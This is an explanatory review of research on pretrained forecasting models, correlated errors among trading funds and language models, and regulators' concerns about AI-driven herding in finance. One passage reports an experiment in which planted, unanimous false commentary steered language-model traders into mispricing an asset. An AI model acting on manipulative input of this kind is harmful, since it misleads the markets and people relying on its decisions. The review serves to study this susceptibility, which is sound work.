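Pretrained models can be insensitive to changes that look severe. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two such models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three road-traffic datasets. They compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with quieter ones, and sensors in one area with sensors in another, for a total of nine shifts. They measured each shift's severity mainly by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average gap between the two sets of readings when each is sorted from lowest to highest and matched in order.

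In seven of the nine cases, neither model's error rose. The worst failure over time was on weekends in San Diego, where error rose by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM, even though this was the mildest of that dataset's three shifts. Across all nine cases, the severity of a shift and the damage it caused had a rank correlation of −0.47. With so few cases, that is compatible with no relation (p = 0.20), but it doesn't support using severity as a warning.

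The explanation lies in how these models prepare their input. They subtract the mean of the recent history, divide by its standard deviation, make a forecast and then reverse both steps. For any forecaster f of this kind,

f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b

where a is positive. If every reading rises by 1,000, the Wasserstein distance is 1,000, but the forecasts also rise by 1,000 and the error stays the same. This protection is complete only when the whole history lies in the new regime. If a break falls inside the history, the mean that the model subtracts mixes old and new values, as a training window does.

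The San Diego results fit this account. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays but only 2% higher on Sundays. The model received 128 hours of history, which for most of Saturday contained no earlier weekend data. By Sunday, that history included all of Saturday. One day of weekend data may have been enough for the model to recover, though Sunday traffic may simply be easier to forecast.

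Some shifts look harmless partly because the test periods are easier. Off-peak traffic is more predictable, and even a plain historical average did better on it. When Bishi and colleagues measured skill relative to that average, the correlation between severity and damage was 0.02, so severity still didn't predict damage. In San Diego, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by 34% off-peak, but its relative error rose by 63% because there were fewer cars. These regimes also return every day or week, which makes them an easier test than a lasting change.

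The two models' errors moved in the same direction in all nine cases and by similar amounts in most. Differences in how difficult the test periods were would explain some of this agreement. Still, keeping one model as a backup for the other would have helped little on San Diego weekends, when the historical average beat both.

Repairing the weekend failure depends heavily on having data from the new regime. A method that adjusts the model to each new history improved its weekday forecasts but raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes. Specialised traffic networks did far better if their training data included weekends. With equal amounts of training data, one had a weekend error of 15.4 when weekends were included and 29.3 when they were not. For the pretrained models, the best remedy was to check the calendar and use the historical average at weekends, which reduced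 the error to 21.6, but this cannot be done for a break that nobody foresees.

### Blind spots in simple series

Pretrained models also fail on some patterns that look easy. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on artificial series from 28 simple processes, including straight lines, waves and exponential growth.

All three models pulled their forecasts towards the historical mean. On a scale where 0.5 means no pull, they averaged 0.66 to 0.80 on trends and repeating patterns. They also flattened exponential growth. A forecaster biased towards the old mean will recover slowly from a location shift, and three separately built models that share this bias will err in the same direction until they recover. The tests did not measure recovery, so this is an inference from how the models handled other series.

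The models made little use of leading indicators either. In one test, Ghoroghchian and colleagues paired a random walk with a second series that revealed its future values. Chronos-2's error relative to a naive forecast fell only from 1.02 to 0.98. In a test with real data, they forecast the flow of the Delaware River at one gauge using a second gauge 100 miles away, with a lag of about 14 hours between the two. Adding the second gauge reduced the error of an 840-parameter linear model by 24%, but Chronos-2's by only 6%. Chronos-2 had been more accurate without the second gauge, so the two models ended up with almost equal errors, 6.69 and 6.74.

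Chronos-2 learned to use leading indicators when it was fine-tuned on series that had them, and fine-tuning on exponential series improved several measures by more than 50%. But when the researchers trained it on all 28 processes together, the gains were only a few percent, and it still used the indicators poorly. They suspect the network cannot learn all the patterns at once, but acknowledge that longer training might help.

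## When models' own actions move the outcome in financial markets

Investors trade on forecasts of share prices, and their trades move those prices, whereas a forecast of electricity demand hardly affects how much power people use. If many funds act on similar forecasts, bad news can set off a wave of selling that makes all those forecasts less accurate.

### How selling leads to more selling

Suppose the models of ten funds all rate the same stock as cheap. Each fund holds $1 billion of it, bought with $200 million of its investors' money and $800 million of borrowed money. Each fund's leverage, the ratio of its holdings to its investors' money, is therefore 5, the most its lenders allow. Selling $1 billion of the stock lowers its price by 1.25%.

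Bad news then cuts the price by 4%. Each fund loses $40 million, a fifth of its own money, and its leverage rises to 6. To return to the limit it must sell

sale = (leverage − 1) × price fall × holdings

which is 4 × 0.04 × $1 billion, or $160 million. The ten funds together sell $1.6 billion, and this lowers the price by another 2%. That loss puts them over the limit again, so they sell more.

| Round | Price fall | Sale by each fund | Sale by all ten |
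|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the news) | 4.0% | $160 million | $1.6 billion |
| 2 | 2.0% | $64 million | $640 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | $23 million | $230 million |
| All later rounds | 0.4% | $12 million | $120 million |

The price ends up 7.1% lower, and each fund has lost 32% of its own money. If only one fund had held the stock, the price would have fallen 4.2% and that fund would have lost 21%. A model that forecast no change would therefore be wrong by 7.1% instead of 4.2%, and the extra error is the same for every model.

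Testing a model on past prices may not reveal the danger of ten funds selling the same stock at once. If few funds held the stock in the past, the record contains no such episode. The price can also recover once the forced selling stops, so a fund may have to sell before its model's rating of the stock as cheap proves correct.

### Forecasts, positions and funding

In this example the funds have similar forecasts, similar positions and similar limits on borrowing. Real funds may share only one of these. One fund may buy a chipmaker's stock because its price has been rising, and another because an analyst expects higher profits. Their forecasts have little in common, but both lose money if the stock falls. Two funds with the same forecast may also hold different positions because one of them hedges, offsetting its risk with other trades.

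Funds with different forecasts and positions may still have to sell assets at the same time if they all borrow from one bank and it asks them for more collateral.

| What the funds share | How it causes joint losses | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Their models make the same error | Each model's predictions and the outcomes |
| Positions | The same assets fall in price | Holdings before the losses |
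| Funding pressure | Lenders or investors want money back at once | Demands for collateral, loan terms and withdrawals |

Returns alone cannot distinguish among these causes, because all three produce losses on the same days.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, which choose stocks by statistical rules, suffered very large losses. They held stocks they expected to do well and bet against stocks they expected to do badly, which was meant to protect them from movements in the overall market.

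Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), simulated a simple rule of this kind. Each day the rule bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. Without borrowing, it lost about 6.9% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained about 5.9% on Friday.

Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had sold such a portfolio quickly, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses in unrelated markets. The sales lowered the prices of stocks that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. Those funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses or reduce their borrowing, which pushed prices further in the same direction. Profits from such rules had shrunk over the previous decade, and funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns, so moderate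 price changes did more damage.

Friday's rebound is the best evidence that forced selling caused the losses. If the relation between past and future returns had permanently broken down, most of the loss would probably not have reversed in one day. A fund that had already sold its positions would have missed the recovery, even though the rule it had used to choose them was working again.

The explanation remains a hypothesis because Khandani and Lo inferred the selling from simulated returns and fund performance, without records of each fund's trades or its lenders' demands. The funds had probably made similar forecasts, since they applied similar rules to the same price data. That would explain why they held the same stocks, but it doesn't mean their models all failed that week.

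### Joint losses in 2026

Three kinds of hedge fund lost money together on several days in 2026. Fundamental long-short funds employ stock pickers who choose which companies to buy and which to bet against. Systematic funds trade by computer rules, and multi-strategy funds divide their money among teams with different approaches. All three fell by more than 0.8% on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to Goldman Sachs data cited in HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting. The data show no day between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025 when all three fell that much.

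A fourth such day came a week later. On 22 October all three fell by more than 1% for the first time since the pandemic, according to a Goldman report quoted by the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 in *市场质疑AI投资回报，对冲基金遭遇疫情以来最广泛回撤* (2026).

Crowded positions are the documented explanation for the October losses. An unexpectedly high US inflation figure had revived expectations of higher interest rates, which hurt companies spending heavily on AI. AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026) adds that investors increasingly doubted whether this spending would pay off soon. According to HedgeCo.Net, Goldman's records of its clients' trades show that hedge funds were net sellers of a basket of about 100 AI-related stocks on every trading day from 8 to 14 October. They were mostly selling stocks they already owned, not placing new bets against them.

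Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management told Reuters that much of the industry had been trading the same theme, even where portfolios looked very different. This is evidence of correlated positions, but it doesn't show that machine-learning models made the same error. Stock pickers, who rely on human judgement, lost 0.9% in one session that week, about as much as systematic funds, which lost roughly 1%. The reports also don't show that lenders forced the sales. Funds may have chosen to reduce their risk.

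The number of days when returns fall below a fixed threshold can also rise just because markets become more volatile. Suppose three funds have normally distributed daily returns that average zero, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. If each fund's standard deviation is 0.4%, all three will fall by more than 0.8% on the same day about once every three years. If it is 0.6%, this will happen about three times a year, with no change in the correlation. Markets were volatile on 15 October, when South Korea's main share index fell by more than 7%. The three dates are therefore weak evidence that funds' returns had become more closely correlated, though Goldman's trading data are good evidence that many funds owned the same stocks.

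Trend-following funds, which bet that recent price movements will continue, had their worst week in two years soon afterwards, according to a Goldman note described in Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026). Trend-following rules make similar wrong forecasts when a trend reverses, but the weekly loss alone doesn't show how much of the damage came from those forecasts and how much from crowded positions.

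### Seven language models as traders

Unlike fund returns, an experiment can show what each model does with the same information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues, including Lo, tested whether language models trade alike and what happens to prices when they do.

They divided each trader's action into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, so it pushes the price towards that value. The non-corrective part is everything else. If traders' non-corrective parts are positively correlated, adding more traders cannot cancel them completely, just as averaging forecasts cannot remove the error they share. When each non-corrective part has variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ².

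Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, used a regression to remove the response to the gap, and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models.

The non-corrective parts had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging more models could not reduce this below 0.010, about half. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' non-corrective parts, so averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

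Pairs of more capable models were more closely correlated. Ross and colleagues measured capability, meaning general ability, with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. A pair's average MMLU-Pro score, together with whether the two models had the same developer, explained 58% of the variation in correlation. Using Chatbot Arena ratings instead of MMLU-Pro scores explained 47.5%. Having the same developer made no significant difference in either analysis.

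Ross and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that using models from more developers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. They list two models from each of four developers as candidates for the experiment, so any seven of them contain only three same-developer pairs, too few to rule out a sizeable effect of sharing a developer. The 21 correlations are also not independent, because each of the seven models appears in six pairs. Many of the models are small, inexpensive versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the trend may not continue among the strongest models.

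A non-corrective action is not necessarily a mistake. The regression removed only the response to the gap, but the scenarios also contained price trends and analysts' views. If two models respond sensibly to the analysts, their remaining actions will be correlated. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this when they define the term, though they later describe the result as correlated errors.

Random variation in the answers lowers measured correlations, so it could also explain part of the link with capability. Suppose every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.8. If 60% of the variance in each of two weak models' averaged answers is random, their measured correlation will be 0.32. If only 10% is random for two strong models, theirs will be 0.72. The strong models would then look much more alike only because their answers are more consistent.

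### Prices with accurate and false information

Ross and colleagues next built a simulated market with a single asset. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66 of 100. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved according to

new price = old price + δ × (purchases − sales) / number of traders

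where a larger δ means that trades move the price more. The language models could see recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the asset's true value.

Each market used one of three language models, and Ross and colleagues ran each set-up five times with different random numbers. They measured tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value. As language models replaced noise traders, tracking error fell steadily for all three models. In markets with no noise traders, the model that traded most aggressively on the gap had the lowest error.

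| Model | Response to the gap | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Traders that behave alike can make prices more accurate, because if they all have good information, their similar trades bring the price to the right level faster.

A second experiment added eight comments to every round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the language models still priced the asset better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower one. Tracking error then rose with the share of language models. When they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as high as in a market of only noise traders.

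With the generic comments, every order the language models placed moved the price towards the true value. With the false ones, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. Sonnet was the most capable of the three by both measures, so this result is consistent with the claim that more capable models can be riskier. But the test covered only three models, with three runs per condition.

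The commentary also supplied the conclusion. A trader who followed it would value a $120 asset at between $84 and $96, and would sell at $100 when the right decision was to buy. The experiment therefore mostly measured how readily the models accept a unanimous false claim, and did not test whether they would reach the same wrong conclusion on their own. All the language models in a market were copies of one model reading the same comments, so the results can't show how much a mixture of models would have helped.

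The market had no lenders or forced selling, so these pricing errors arose without feedback from leverage. Ross and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including a single asset whose true value does not depend on trading. In real markets, traders who noticed the price was too low could profit by buying, which might limit the damage.

Language models may still behave less alike than other kinds of automated trader. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulations in which language models were less coordinated but harder to predict than reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards. This is compatible with the findings of Ross and colleagues, who compared language models with one another and with random traders.

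### AI adoption and market risk

Each firm has a reason to use the most accurate model it can get, even if the market would be safer if firms used more varied models, much as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring example. The literature review in *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) cites two papers from 2026 on how market risk grows as more investors use AI.

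The first, by Meng and Chen, models a market in which investors choose whether to adopt AI. The AI traders receive correlated signals, and their predictions affect the prices they are trying to predict. In the model, risk grows more than proportionally with the share of investors who adopt AI. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If AI users account for a share a of all trading and make the same error with variance σ², that error adds a²σ² to the variance of total trading. Doubling the share from 20% to 40% quadruples the added variance. If their errors were independent, the added variance would be close to zero in a large market.

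Meng and Chen also tested their model on the quarterly lists of holdings that large investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. To separate the effect of AI adoption from other differences between investors, they used a shift-share instrument, which predicts how much each unit will change by combining its earlier make-up with economy-wide trends. Holdings are good evidence of correlated positions, but they omit the forecasts behind those positions and the amount the managers had borrowed, so they can't show that shared model errors caused the risk.

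The second paper, by Qiu and Han, models AI traders that share an internal representation, meaning that their networks encode the state of the market in the same way. Their predictions can vary in calm periods and still converge under stress. If this happens in real markets, a low correlation between models' errors in calm periods would be a poor guide to how much protection using several models will give in a crisis.

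### An effect that changes sign

Toledo and colleagues argue that similar algorithms can steady a market in one regime and destabilise it in another. Their model concerns funds that lend to emerging economies after unexpected changes in US interest rates. Each algorithmic fund sees a noisy signal, with

noise = √φ × common part + √(1 − φ) × own part

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the noise variance that the funds have in common. With very many funds, the own parts cancel and only the common part affects total lending. If φ is 0, the funds are collectively well informed and steady the flow of money. If φ is high enough, their shared errors amplify the shock.

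The level of φ at which algorithmic funds start to do harm drops when conditions in the borrowing country worsen, because the signals become noisier. As a simplified example, suppose algorithmic funds replace investors whose errors would have added a variance of 0.5 to total lending. If the signal noise has a variance of 1, the funds add φ × 1, which is an improvement as long as φ is below 0.5. If stress doubles the noise variance to 2, they add 2φ, and the threshold drops to 0.25. Funds with φ = 0.4 would then add more variance than the investors they replaced, even though the funds are no more alike than before.

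Toledo and colleagues studied flows of money into the shares of 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. Herding by algorithmic funds was associated with larger outflows after US interest-rate shocks, but only when volatility was high. Faster trading alone had no comparable effect.

They acknowledge weaknesses in this result. It is statistically significant when they define stress by the VIX, a measure of expected share-price volatility in the United States, but not when they define it by calendar years. It also weakens when they exclude the 2008–09 crisis. And although the theory predicts an effect on the variability of lending, the test measures an effect on average flows.

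The finding that algorithmic funds amplify outflows only in turbulent periods supports half of the predicted reversal. Supporting the other half would require evidence that these funds reduce outflows in calm periods. The data also begin more than two decades before language models came into wide use, so they are weak evidence about the effects of current AI.

### What central banks know and what they fear

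Financial authorities have warned for several years that similar AI models could make firms act alike. *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this argument published by the European Central Bank (ECB), says that wide adoption of AI might increase herding and the correlation between markets.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) describes how traders may take similar positions if they rely on a few shared models or datasets, or arrive at similar designs independently. A shock could then force those with borrowed money to sell at the same time, partly because each firm may ignore how its own sales affect the market. The Bank also notes that AI could improve risk management, and that investment products tailored to individual clients could make markets less correlated.

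The Bank's evidence is mainly about how firms use AI. In a 2024 survey, 72% of financial firms used AI or planned to use it to improve internal processes, and 64% to detect fraud. About half reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Algorithmic trading firms already used established methods such as decision trees, but autonomous AI trading did not yet appear widespread. None of this measures whether different firms' models make the same errors. The Bank presents correlated trading as a possible future scenario.

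The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, puts more weight on model uniformity. In its December 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) rank uniformity third among eleven existing features of AI that could make the system less stable, after the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers. They judge that uniformity adds to four of five sources of systemic risk, including common exposures and borrowing.

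Cecchetti and colleagues cite figures showing that the four largest suppliers of risk-management software have more than half of their market, and the three largest suppliers of financial reporting and analytics software have more than 60% of theirs. Shared software could lead firms to make the same errors, but firms can use the same program with different data and settings. The paper also notes that risk management was uniform before AI, because risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks and aim for the same best practice. Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to make herding worse, but they don't measure how much.

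They are more reassuring about flash crashes, sudden price collapses that fast automated trading can set off. So far prices have quickly returned to their earlier levels and few institutions have suffered. But they worry that AI could speed up reactions in other parts of the financial system and spread the damage beyond high-frequency traders.

The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI. ECB president Christine Lagarde said in a speech that most uses still involved limited autonomy, but that AI agents were starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

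The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns of heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers. It treats this as an operational risk, which differs from the risk of correlated forecasts. An outage at a shared provider cuts off a service to many firms at once, whereas firms that share a model's errors make the same bad decisions while the service works normally.

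The same issue contains Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the article argues that institutions can face shared risks from the same technology even when they use it for different tasks. Its evidence includes surveys of AI use. Roughly a fifth of EU businesses were using some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points from the year before. But the surveys differ in definitions, questions and populations, so their results are not directly comparable.

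The article calls for better data on AI use. To test the concern about uniformity, regulators would need to know which models inform which decisions and how those models respond to the same shock. They could then compare the responses with firms' holdings and borrowing to see whether similar forecasts had led to similar positions, and which firms would have to sell if prices fell.
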